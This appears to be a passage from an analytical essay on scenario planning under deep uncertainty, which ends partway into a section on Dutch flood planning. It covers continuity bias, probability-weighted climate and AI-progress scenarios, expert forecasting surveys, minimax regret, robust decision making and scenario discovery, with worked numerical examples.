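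*Global Discontinuity* (2023) traces the same pattern through fifty years of global scenarios. The models of the 1970s allowed for drastic social change. In the 1990s the Global Scenario Group wrote three families of scenarios: "Conventional Worlds", in which existing structures survive, "Barbarization", in which they decay, and "Great Transitions", in which something better replaces them. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 explicitly excluded "surprise" and "disaster" futures. When climate researchers designed a new set in the 2010s, some urged them to include radical political change and faster technological change than expected, but the finished simulations contained neither.

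The paper attributes this "continuity bias" partly to gradualist researchers, who hope that the surprises will average out over a long period. Scientific caution also contributes, because reviewers want strong evidence for an unusual claim and nobody can supply it for an event in 2060. In many assessments, governments have to agree on the text, and this need for consensus even prevented the IPCC from giving its scenarios imaginative titles. Finally, modellers prefer what they can calculate, and they often write the accompanying stories too.

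These causes are believable, but the paper bases them on its authors' collective experience and acknowledges that it pays little attention to business and military scenarios, which may handle surprise better. It describes the Global Scenario Group's scenarios as the only set to highlight discontinuous change, and Paul Raskin, one of the paper's authors, helped create them.

The paper also calls smooth continuity "arguably the least plausible" future, which goes too far. Suppose there are ten possible breaks, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of happening in the next thirty years. The chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that one particular break happens and the others do not is about 4%, so a smooth future is much more likely than any one of these single-break futures. But the chance of at least one break is 65%, so a set with only smooth scenarios will probably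 miss something important. This weaker claim is enough to justify including breaks in a set.

### Breaks that build up from ordinary trends

A break can begin without a dramatic event. Some futures researchers use the term "hidden discontinuity" for a break that arises from a combination of unspectacular trends or from a long, slow process. None of the trends looks alarming when plotted separately.

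The oil shock was partly of this kind. American oil production had peaked, and natural gas production levelled off in 1972 because the government held down gas prices. Power companies were not developing new coal because they expected nuclear plants, but there were too few of them. Meanwhile energy demand kept growing by 3–4% a year.

Suppose these trends combine in a country that uses 100 units of energy, produces 80 and imports 20. Demand grows by 4%, as it has for years, but domestic production has stopped growing. The country has to import all four extra units, so its imports jump by 20% in a single year. If several large economies do this at once, and exporters have no spare capacity, an ordinary rate of growth causes a crisis. Planners looking for hidden discontinuities can therefore start with quantities such as imports or spare capacity, which are the difference between two much larger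 quantities and can change sharply when either of those changes slightly.

Similar reasoning appears in work on AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which AI contributes to manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights. None of these harms is catastrophic at first, but together they weaken the institutions that would normally contain them, and society eventually collapses. Her account contrasts with stories of a sudden takeover by machines, such as *AI 2027*.

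### Ways to imagine a shock

The simplest technique is to add a wild card, an event of low probability and high impact, to a finished scenario. A planner could take RTE's N2 mix, for example, and suppose that in 2045 inspectors find the same defect in every new reactor. The team then works out how many reactors have to close, for how long, and whether batteries and imports can cover a winter evening without them. The defect may never occur, but the exercise shows that reactors of one design can all fail together, a risk that planners would miss if they relied on average reliability. *Global Discontinuity* describes a project that tested the new climate scenarios this way, with shocks that included a global pandemic and the collapse of the internet.

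Wild cards work best for jumps. Adding one leaves the rest of the scenario in place, so the team may never ask whether the shock would change how the system works. For deeper changes, *Global Discontinuity* suggests modelling the periods before and after the break with different equations, separated by a phase of disorder. It also recommends agent-based models, which simulate many individuals or firms and let the overall pattern emerge from their behaviour. It does not build such a model, and modellers would still have to guess the equations for the period after the break.

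Another approach starts from extreme cases. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, takes it from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who asked how surprised a person would be if something happened. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a planner who adds a tenth scenario must take some probability from the other nine. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so a planner can regard any number of futures as perfectly possible. The planner then focuses on the best and worst outcomes that would not be too surprising. Wack applied a related idea to a comfortable future in his "three miracles", pushing the usual expansion plan to its limit until managers could see what it required.

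Planners can also begin with a failure and work backwards. The psychologist Gary Klein calls one version a "premortem". The leader tells the team that it is 2045 and the country has just had a winter of power cuts, and each person writes down a cause before anyone speaks. For each cause, the group then works out the last date on which somebody could have prevented the failure, and what that person would have noticed at the time. This helps with breaks that nobody has listed as a driving force, because the team does not need to name the cause in advance. Junior staff can also criticise the plan more easily, because the leader has already said that it failed.

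### Tests for an imagined break

Practitioners argue that a break must have causes, just as a trend must, and that a team can examine those causes. This is their reply to the objection that people can imagine anything and a finance ministry cannot prepare for everything.

Wack's team checked whether each actor had good reason to do what the story required. Iran's reserves, for example, would start to shrink after about five years, so it would want higher prices and perhaps lower production, whatever it thought of the West. The planners also asked what could prevent the break. They found that it would be delayed only if reserves on a Middle Eastern scale were discovered in a country able to spend the revenue, or if the consuming countries seized the oilfields, and they ruled out both. This test is useful because it makes supporters of the smooth future defend their assumptions too.

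Jedlička tests AI scenarios for causal coherence. He wants them to name the social mechanisms, the recurrent processes that connect one step to the next. In a bank run, for example, a false rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers act on it. He objects that every feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario, and in a similar one by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes matters worse. People lose their jobs and influence, but nobody organises effective opposition. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, much as the rumour ruins the bank.

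These tests can show that a story is missing a step, but not how likely a coherent story is. Psychologists have found in experiments that a detailed account can seem more probable just because it is vivid. Mechanisms do not necessarily narrow the choice of stories either. Jedlička's list includes both people's attachment to AI and their resistance to being pushed into using it, so it can support a story of easy adoption or one of revolt. He says he wants to widen the range of plausible futures.

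Another difficulty is that a team judges what is plausible using the same picture of the world that the exercise is supposed to challenge. Jefferson reports that in January 1976 Shell's planners expected nuclear power to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990. They did include a "nuclear disappointment" case, but Shell withdrew its support for nuclear power only two years later because plants took so long to build. The following year's scenarios did much better on solar panels, which the planners identified as the most likely challenger to coal and nuclear power outside the oil industry. They expected the costs of solar panels to fall steeply, but no major impact before the first decades of the twenty-first century. Both forecasts could have passed a test of coherence at the time.

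A team can also predict a break correctly but be wrong about how it will start. Shell's planners expected the oil crisis to start with a negotiation in 1975, but it started with a war in 1973. Their warning was still useful because it was based on reserves, spending needs and rising imports, which would have made almost any interruption dangerous. Planners who face a new technology have fewer facts of this kind. They can count the data centres under construction and the chips on order, but they can't work out from either number what the resulting AI systems will be able to do.

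## The case for attaching probabilities to scenarios

Planners who cannot check an imagined abrupt change against facts still have to decide how much to spend on it. Advocates of probabilities argue that planners who buy batteries for one scenario, flood pumps for another and nothing for a third are already weighting the scenarios, and should state the weights so that other people can check them.

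### The weights inside a budget

Suppose a ministry has €100 million to prepare for two possible futures. Money spent on one is useless in the other, and returns diminish, so that each doubling of a budget adds the same benefit. If the first future has probability p and the ministry spends x million on it, the expected benefit is proportional to

p · ln(x) + (1 − p) · ln(100 − x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is highest when x = 100p, so a ministry that gives the first future a 70% chance should spend €70 million on it. A ministry that calls the two futures equally plausible but spends €90 million on the first is acting as if the first were nine times as likely, or as if being prepared for it mattered nine times as much. The budget alone does not show which. Two officials could agree on the split for opposite reasons, and would find out only by stating their probabilities separately.

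The statistician Abraham Wald proved a more general result in the 1940s. If no alternative, or mixture of alternatives, does at least as well as a plan in every scenario and better in at least one, then some set of weights on the scenarios makes that plan the best on average. Even if the planners chose it using a rule that ignores probability, a critic can work out the weights and ask whether anyone believes them.

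*The Scenario Culture* points out that a team that leaves out a scenario for being unlikely has already made an assumption about its probability. It also quotes a manager at National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity network, who said in 2014 that the company applied no probabilities but liked to believe that "each scenario is equally plausible". Taken literally, that also implies probabilities, such as 25% each for four scenarios that cover every possibility.

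### The IPCC's forty scenarios

The best-known dispute over this question concerns the emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. The IPCC presented all 40 scenarios, which came from six computer models, as equally sound and gave none a probability. Its next climate assessment combined them with different estimates of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

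Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected that a government could do little with such a range. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider 2001), a commentary in *Nature*, he argued that policy had to start from an estimate of how likely dangerous warming was, and that if experts would not make that estimate, less qualified people would.

Warming of 5.8°C required both the highest emissions and the most sensitive climate. If three levels of emissions and three of climate sensitivity are equally likely and independent, that combination has a probability of one in nine, or 11%. Someone who gives the highest emissions only a 5% chance would put the probability below 2%. A coastal city might build quite different defences for these two probabilities, but the published range is the same for both.

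Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted research on all the potential outcomes instead of guesses about the most likely ones. They argued that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated measurements, whereas nobody can rerun the twenty-first century and count how often it ends with high emissions. An expert's probability would only be an opinion, and readers might mistake it for a measurement.

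*The Scenario Culture* suggests another reason for the IPCC's reluctance to assign probabilities. The IPCC reports to governments, whose decisions help determine emissions, so publishing a probability could itself change emissions. If governments read that high emissions are 80% likely, they may act to prevent them, or give up trying.

This objection is strong when the readers are choosing between the scenarios, as the world's governments do when they act together. But a Dutch engineer designing a dyke has to assume something about global emissions. Schneider's later work was mostly for readers who are making the choice. In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) estimated how likely different pathways were to cause dangerous warming, given the uncertainty about the climate's response. Governments can use these estimates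 to compare the risks of their choices without predicting which one they will make, but the engineer still has to decide what emissions to assume.

### How the highest pathway became a baseline

The next set of IPCC pathways had no probabilities either. The highest of the four, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating it produces by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. *The Scenario Culture* describes it as a future with no new policies to reduce emissions, which reach three times today's level. Many researchers, journalists and officials therefore called RCP8.5 "business as usual" and used it as the baseline for studies of climate damage.

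In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to present the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as business as usual. They wrote that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would generally require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. A study that compares RCP8.5 with strong climate policy therefore exaggerates what the policy achieves, since emissions would probably have been lower than in RCP8.5 even without the policy. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that its cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total, and considered it useful for planning up to the middle of the century.

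These findings are compatible because the pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a good match over fifteen years is weak evidence about coal use in 2100. RCP8.5 is still useful for a stress test, and severe warming could also follow from lower emissions if the climate proves unusually sensitive. But a stress test and a baseline serve different purposes, and readers could not tell from the label RCP8.5 which one they were getting.

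A stated probability would have made the mistake harder to make, though the first estimate might have been poor. The pathways appeared around 2011, after China's coal consumption had grown extremely fast for a decade and before solar power became cheap. Experts might well have given RCP8.5 a high probability then and lowered it later. Advocates of probabilities would consider that an advantage, because a published number can be revised in public. In its 2021 report, the IPCC still assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, but it noted that other researchers considered the highest-emission ones unlikely.

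### Stories and classes

There is also a mathematical objection to giving a scenario a probability. Suppose a country orders ten reactors, and each has an independent 50% chance of finishing late. A scenario in which six particular reactors are late and the other four are on time has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024, and so does every other scenario that specifies the outcome for all ten. Adding each reactor's opening date would make the probability smaller still.

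But 386 of those 1,024 stories have at least six late reactors, so the class "most of the programme runs late" has a probability of about 38%, even though any particular story in it almost certainly won't happen. In reality the delays would probably be linked, since the same contractors might build several reactors. This would make very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but the distinction between story and class would remain.

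Planners can therefore attach the probability to a class of scenarios and use a detailed story to illustrate the class. The classes must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, which may require one called "something else". As a drawback, *The Scenario Culture* mentions that a planning model needs a specific price, so someone has to choose one from a class such as "high electricity prices". The story supplies that price, but the probability applies to the whole class, so the planner should also check other prices in it.

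### Asking about the pace of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how accurately people predict events, has attached probabilities to three scenarios it wrote for AI in 2030. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions). FRI's most detailed probabilities for the scenarios come from a related survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and is reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

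In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or even days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so the rapid scenario could arrive while regulation or caution kept most of the technology out of use. But Karger and colleagues counted a capability only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

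The average probabilities were similar across quite different groups:

| Group | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The survey also included 52 people who worked in the AI industry or on AI policy. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, they gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The team contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121 in its final sample. It reweighted the economists by experience and region to make them more representative, but did not reweight the other groups.

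Survey respondents judged which of the three scenarios would be the best overall match, so none of these numbers is the probability that a whole description comes true. Every possible future counts toward the scenario it most resembles, so a future in which AI advances far beyond the rapid description counts as rapid, and one in which AI stops improving counts as slow.

### What the first panel was asked

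FRI originally reported that the average expert in LEAP's first survey saw a 23% chance that 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). But the questionnaire had asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained why these are different quantities in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

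Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks a panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, but would wrongly report it 20% of the time if progress had been slower. The probability that the panel reports rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. To forecast the share of panelists who will report it, the expert must also estimate how united the panel will be in each case. titotal suspected that many respondents had instead answered the more natural question of how likely rapid progress is, and one superforecaster admitted doing so.

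FRI corrected the text but defended the design, because experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario happened, and a forecast of their votes can at least be scored. That aim is reasonable, but the design makes the answers harder to use today. The later survey improved on it by asking for probabilities, though these were still probabilities that a panel of experts would judge a given scenario to be the best match. An economist who answered 14% for rapid progress, and assumed the panel would err one time in ten in either direction, would personally give rapid progress a probability of only 5%. Most respondents probably did no such calculation, so the 14% is best read as a personal probability somewhere between 5% and slightly above 14%.

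A comparison within LEAP shows how much the wording matters. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in that case a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, slightly less than the first survey's 23% for rapid progress by 2030. AGI by this definition is more demanding than a "best match", but a planner who saw only one of these figures would still get a quite different idea of how much time was left than a planner who saw only the other.

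### Disagreement and track records

Critics also argue that experts disagree too much for an average to mean anything. On LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. In the 2026 survey, the middle half of the AI specialists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.5% to 60%. Some other exercises average far fewer forecasters. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, a project by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, attached probabilities to events in four scenarios for 2030. Each question had five or six forecasters on average, and the organisers warned readers against treating the results as authoritative.

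Two economists can produce different growth forecasts because one thinks rapid AI progress is more likely, or because one thinks it would have a larger effect. Karger and colleagues asked economists about both and separated the two sources of disagreement statistically. Most of the long-run disagreement was about the effects. Even if rapid progress were certain, the economists' typical 80% range for annual US growth in the late 2040s would run from 1% to 7%. A finance ministry that knew which scenario would occur would therefore still have much of its uncertainty about growth.

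Forecasters can build a track record across many different events, even if each event, like the arrival of AGI, happens at most once. This partly answers the other common objection, that one-off events have no track record. Researchers can check whether things given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. They can also test experts first on questions whose answers are known, and give more weight to those who do well, a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. These checks establish skill at the kind of question tested, usually over months or a few years, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050.

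The record so far suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. A more recent example concerns the longest software task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert on the panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new model reached 3.1 hours, more than four-fifths of the expected rise. Planners might reasonably raise the probability of rapid progress somewhat to allow for this, though forecasters who underestimate test scores may not also underestimate changes in the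 wider economy.

### When a rough number is enough

Many decisions depend only on whether a probability is above or below a threshold. For example, a precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents is worth taking at any probability above 5%. The experts' disagreement matters to such a decision only if their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Writing an emergency plan for rapid AI progress is cheap, and would be justified even at 1%, which is well below all the group averages. Rebuilding the whole benefits system in advance, on the assumption that most jobs will disappear, would be justified only at a probability far above any of those averages. A ministry could make both decisions without settling whether the right figure is 5% or 18%.

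Sometimes the choice between those figures makes little difference, even in money. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecasts that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 will be $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If we leave out the moderate case for simplicity, a 5% chance of rapid progress gives an average of about $47 billion, and an 18% chance gives about $50 billion. Both are more than double the nearly $21 billion reported in 2025, so the case for spending more on prevention does not depend on the pace of AI.

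The same survey gives a similar result for catastrophes. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% after slow progress and 5% after rapid progress. If rapid progress has a 5% chance, the weighted average risk is 1.2%. If it has an 18% chance, the average is 1.7%. A government that would act on a risk of 1% should act in either case. It would do better to question the two risk estimates, since there are no comparable past events to base them on, than to refine the weights.

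Precision matters more when the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold, or when someone must decide how much to spend. With the €100 million budget described earlier, a 5% chance would mean spending €5 million and an 18% chance €18 million. LEAP's most recent published survey, from June and July 2026, does not help with this choice because it gives no new probabilities for the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* compares outcomes under slow and rapid progress, such as 1.65 million annual deaths from three major diseases in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

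If the decision can wait, planners can ask in advance how future evidence should change the probability. In *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the AI testing organisation METR, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. A ministry with such an estimate could spend the €5 million now and agree which test result would release the rest.

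## The case for plans that hold up across many futures

Advocates of robust planning want governments to choose, more often, a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is the best plan in none of them. They turn to probabilities only once they know which ones the choice depends on. For example, a ministry that spends €5 million now and releases the rest after an agreed test result does not need a precise probability today.

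Advocates of plans that hold up across many futures mainly argue that people can often agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. An official who expects solar panels to become almost free and a colleague who expects prices to stall may both support a stronger grid, for different reasons. If analysts have to settle the forecast first, opponents of the policy have a reason to attack the forecast, and under deep uncertainty they will often succeed. A plan optimised for a single forecast is also fragile, because optimising removes anything the forecast makes unnecessary, such as spare capacity.

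The best-known method, robust decision making, came out of an argument at RAND about military simulations. In April 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British fleet sailed for the South Atlantic, and everyone knew roughly which forces would meet there. Sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who ran combat simulations to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions, and the sceptics asked what that insight was worth. One answer, from robust decision making, is that a model that cannot predict a battle may still help a commander find out which fleet would cope with the most kinds of battle.

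### Three plans and three futures

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for its power grid, and their costs depend on how fast technology changes. Plan A makes small improvements. Plan B rebuilds the grid for an abrupt change, whether or not one comes. Plan C reinforces only the parts that would take longest to replace. The table gives invented costs in billions of euros, with each plan's regret in brackets.

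| Plan | Slow change | Steady change | Abrupt change | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (0) | 60 (0) | 150 (80) | 80 |
| B | 80 (40) | 75 (15) | 70 (0) | 40 |
| C | 55 (15) | 65 (5) | 95 (25) | 25 |

Regret is the extra cost of a plan in a given future compared with the best plan for that future. For plan j in future f,

regret(j, f) = cost(j, f) − min cost(k, f)

where the minimum runs over every plan k on the list. The "minimax regret" rule picks the plan whose greatest regret is smallest. That is C, although C is not the cheapest plan in any of the three futures. If the team had left out the abrupt future, A would have been the best plan in both of the others, and nobody would have seen that it could cost €80 billion too much.

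Probabilities can also rank the plans. Let p be the chance of abrupt change, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected costs are then:

- A: 50 + 100p
- B: 77.5 − 7.5p
- C: 60 + 35p

A has the lowest expected cost when p is below about 15%, C when p is between about 15% and 41%, and B when p is higher. As expected from Wald's theorem, choosing C amounts to acting as if p were in the middle range.

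But even when C is not the best plan, choosing it adds fairly little cost. If p is 5%, C costs about €7 billion more on average than A. If p is 60%, C costs €8 billion more on average than B, whereas A costs €37 billion more. A ministry whose experts give figures from 5% to 60% can therefore limit its losses by choosing C, without deciding which expert is right. The cost estimates do not have to be exact either, because C remains the minimax choice until its cost in the abrupt future rises from €95 billion to €110 billion.

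A weakness of the rule is that regret depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose we add Plan D, which costs 120, 110 and 50. D is a poor choice by this rule, with a regret of 80 under slow change. But it lowers the best available cost under abrupt change from 70 to 50, so C's greatest regret rises to 45 while B's stays at 40. B is now the better choice under the rule, although the costs of B and C have not changed. Ranking plans by expected cost avoids this problem, because adding D cannot change the order of B and C.

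The reversal is sometimes reasonable, because if D was a serious option, people who have lived through an abrupt change will ask why the government did not choose it. But a department that favours B could also commission D just to make C look worse. Schattschneider warned about this power of whoever defines the alternatives.

The statistician L. J. Savage, who proposed the rule around 1950, had objections to it himself, and *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists several. In a group, a view counts the same however many people hold it, and members can manipulate the result by lying about how they weigh the futures. The rule can also give too much influence to a single unlikely disaster. Savage recommended it only as a rule of thumb, for groups whose members are vague about the probabilities and can all accept the largest loss the chosen plan might bring.

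Users of robust decision making often count the futures in which a plan's regret stays within some limit. With a limit of €25 billion, C passes in all three futures, while A and B each pass in two. With a limit of €10 billion, A passes in two, while B and C each pass in one. Counting reduces the influence of an extreme case, but someone has to set the limit, and a team can change the result by adding near-copies of one future.

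Robustness is also the wrong aim for some people. Lempert and colleagues mention entrepreneurs who would risk a great deal to become very rich, and leaders who want to overturn the established order. Such people care most about the few futures in which they could gain a lot, and might sensibly pick a plan that fails in all the others.

### Breaking a plan on purpose

With three plans and three futures, analysts can work out the regrets by hand. Real decisions involve dozens of uncertain quantities, so analysts use computers to search for futures in which a plan fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes this as running the analysis backward, because it starts with a plan instead of a best estimate of the future.

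The analysts and the people affected first list the uncertainties, the actions available, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them, usually expressed as a computer model. Someone then proposes a plan. The analysts test it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, identify what the failures have in common, and revise the plan. They repeat this until the remaining failures are few and clear enough for decision makers to judge directly.

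Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the process on the question of how the world could grow richer this century without ruining its environment. Their model, adapted from one called Wonderland, divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. The uncertain inputs included economic growth, the cost of cleaner technology, the amount of pollution nature could absorb, and the behaviour of future governments. The team scored plans on four measures of human welfare, because some people care mainly about their own region's income and others about the whole world and its environment.

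None of the fixed policies tested, from staying the course to a crash effort, did well across the full range of futures. The next proposal, called No Increase, required both regions to cut pollution per unit of output as fast as output grew, starting in 2010, so that total pollution would stop rising. It looked robust on the first charts when compared with 15 similar plans.

The team then used a computer search to look for futures in which the plan would fail. The search started from 500 random sets of assumptions and repeatedly changed each one to increase the plan's regret. After the team removed futures with implausible populations, 665 remained. In the worst of them, cleaner technology cost the South about ten times what past experience suggested, while nature could absorb nearly ten times the current level of pollution. No Increase still forced the South to meet the target, wrecking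 the region's economy to prevent damage that would not have happened.

To address this failure, a revised plan called Safety Valve kept the same target but relaxed it wherever the cost exceeded 1% of a region's GDP. It performed much better in futures with fast growth and dirty technology. The computer then found a future in which this plan also failed. Cleaner technology was again expensive, but now people were very sensitive to pollution and future southern governments cared nothing about public health. Safety Valve let pollution grow, and epidemics followed.

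On the study's broadest index of welfare, the worst regret was 13 points for No Increase and 8 for Safety Valve. But in this last future even the best plan on the list made people worse off, which a regret score doesn't show. A plan can have low regret in a disaster simply because every other plan fails too. Lempert and colleagues suggest that the right response might be to look for new kinds of action, such as public health programmes, which their model could not represent.

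No further revision removed every failure, so the team asked how likely the failures would have to be before a government should abandon Safety Valve. They sampled 2,278 plausible futures and found 51 in which its regret was high. They also found the plan that did best in those 51, which enforced looser targets whatever the cost. They calculated that a government should switch to it only if each of the 51 futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The combined probability of the 51 would then be just under a fifth:

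(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19%

The method's main practical attraction is that experts have to answer only one question, whether a particular kind of future has a probability of more than about a fifth. They may be able to answer it even if they disagree about everything else. A conventional analysis would have asked them for a probability distribution for every uncertain input before ranking any plans. But the calculation assumes that the 51 futures are all as likely as one another, and that the same is true within the other 2,227.

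The study was a demonstration with a deliberately simple model, and RAND's own experts stood in for the people affected. Public agencies have since used the method with much more detailed models. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes a study of water shortages, conducted with the seven American states that share the Colorado River. The analysts worked out the best group of projects for each of many futures. Their strategy begins with the projects that appear in most of those groups and adds others depending on which future occurs.

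### Scenarios that come out of the analysis

Teams that build a two-axis grid choose their scenarios before they test any plan. In scenario discovery, analysts test the plan first. They run it through a large number of futures and separate those where it fails from those where it succeeds. They then use an algorithm to look for a short description of the failures, which becomes the scenario.

Suppose a plan fails in 120 of 1,000 simulated futures. A common algorithm for finding the conditions under which it fails starts with a "box" containing all 1,000 futures. At each step, it removes a thin slice from one edge of the box, such as the futures with the slowest growth in demand. It picks the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining futures, and repeats this until the box is small. The final box might show that the plan tends to fail when demand grows by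 more than 3% a year and batteries cost more than a certain amount.

Analysts judge the box by two percentages. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures, and coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. If there are 120 failures in total and the box holds 150 futures, 90 of them failures, its density is 60% and its coverage is 75%. A smaller box with 60 futures and 54 failures has a density of 90% but a coverage of only 45%, so it is a more reliable warning of fewer failures. Analysts have to trade density against coverage, and may add a second box for failures that the first one misses.

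The advantage is that the scenarios are clearly connected to the decision. In the French electricity study, for example, the N2 mix was most at risk of losing its cost advantage if reactors and finance were both expensive. An algorithm would find that combination among thousands of runs without anyone having to think of it first, along with others that nobody had thought of. The people who draw up scenarios also have less opportunity to choose ones that suit them, though they still decide what counts as failure.

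Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt (2013) applied the method to the world copper market in *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty* to find out what kinds of price behaviour were possible and what would cause the harmful ones. Copper prices had been high since 2005, high enough for thieves to steal wiring, and a crisis in the market could slow the move to cleaner energy.

Experts disagreed about how to model copper demand. Some derived it from world population, while others added up the demand from each use. Kwakkel and colleagues built a model for each view, with essentially the same supply side, and ran both across wide ranges of assumptions about ore quality, substitutes for copper and growth in developing countries.

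Earlier applications had sorted runs by their final values. This can miss a crisis, because a price that triples and then collapses may end at the same level as one that never moved. Kwakkel and colleagues therefore grouped the runs by the shape of the whole price curve, picked out the groups with undesirable behaviour, and used the box-finding algorithm to identify the conditions behind them. This is an improvement for planners concerned with abrupt change, which may leave no trace in the final year. Using two models also reduces dependence on a single theory, but only to the extent that one of the two is roughly right.

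### Breaks that the model cannot produce

Even thousands of simulated futures share the limits of the planning model that produced them. If the model's equations cannot produce an abrupt change, a plan may look safe only because the analysts have never tested it against one.

*Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example that compares carbon taxes alone with a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The model has 30 uncertain inputs and simulates many firms that choose between energy technologies and learn from one another. A search produced 1,611 futures that matched the history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in their emissions in the middle of this century. Taxes alone did best when climate damage was small and new technologies spread easily. The combination did best in most other cases, and where it was second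 best, it did only slightly worse than the best option.

The 1,611 futures cover an impressive range of emissions, but the analysts required that no technology spread faster than the fastest case on record. This is a reasonable way to exclude implausible futures, though it means the result cannot show how the policies would perform if a technology did spread faster.

To test Safety Valve, Lempert and colleagues challenged their panel of RAND experts to suggest surprises that would defeat it. The experts proposed a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares nothing for nature. The team changed the model to include each one. In the first version of the technology test, the pace at which the economy became cleaner doubled from 2030.

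Safety Valve still looked robust, but less so, when the team let the breakthrough arrive in any year of the century. The failing futures now had to be only about five times as likely as the others to justify a switch, instead of nearly ten. The threshold for their total probability fell from just under a fifth to about an eighth. The breakthrough was also a mild and welcome surprise that made the environmental problem easier. Lempert and colleagues say their experts could probably have found a surprise that cast real doubt on the plan if they had had more time or a more flexible model.

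They sensibly conclude that leaving out an important future is worse than including an impossible one. Analysts can delete an absurd future if it starts to affect the result, but they cannot examine one that is missing. Robust decision making therefore needs the wild cards and premortems favoured by people who build scenarios around a break. It can then show whether an imagined break would change the choice of plan. In the grid example, somebody had to think of abrupt change, a column no algorithm would have added, and estimate that Plan A would then cost €150 billion.

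### Signposts in the Dutch delta

A plan can also be robust because it changes. Safety Valve, for example, relaxed its target when costs passed a limit. Dutch water planners have developed the idea further, because floods in their country can be deadly and defences can take decades to build. In 1953 the North Sea flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. The country began at once to strengthen its dikes and build dams and storm barriers, and the work took about half a century, according to ClimateChangePost, a website about climate change.

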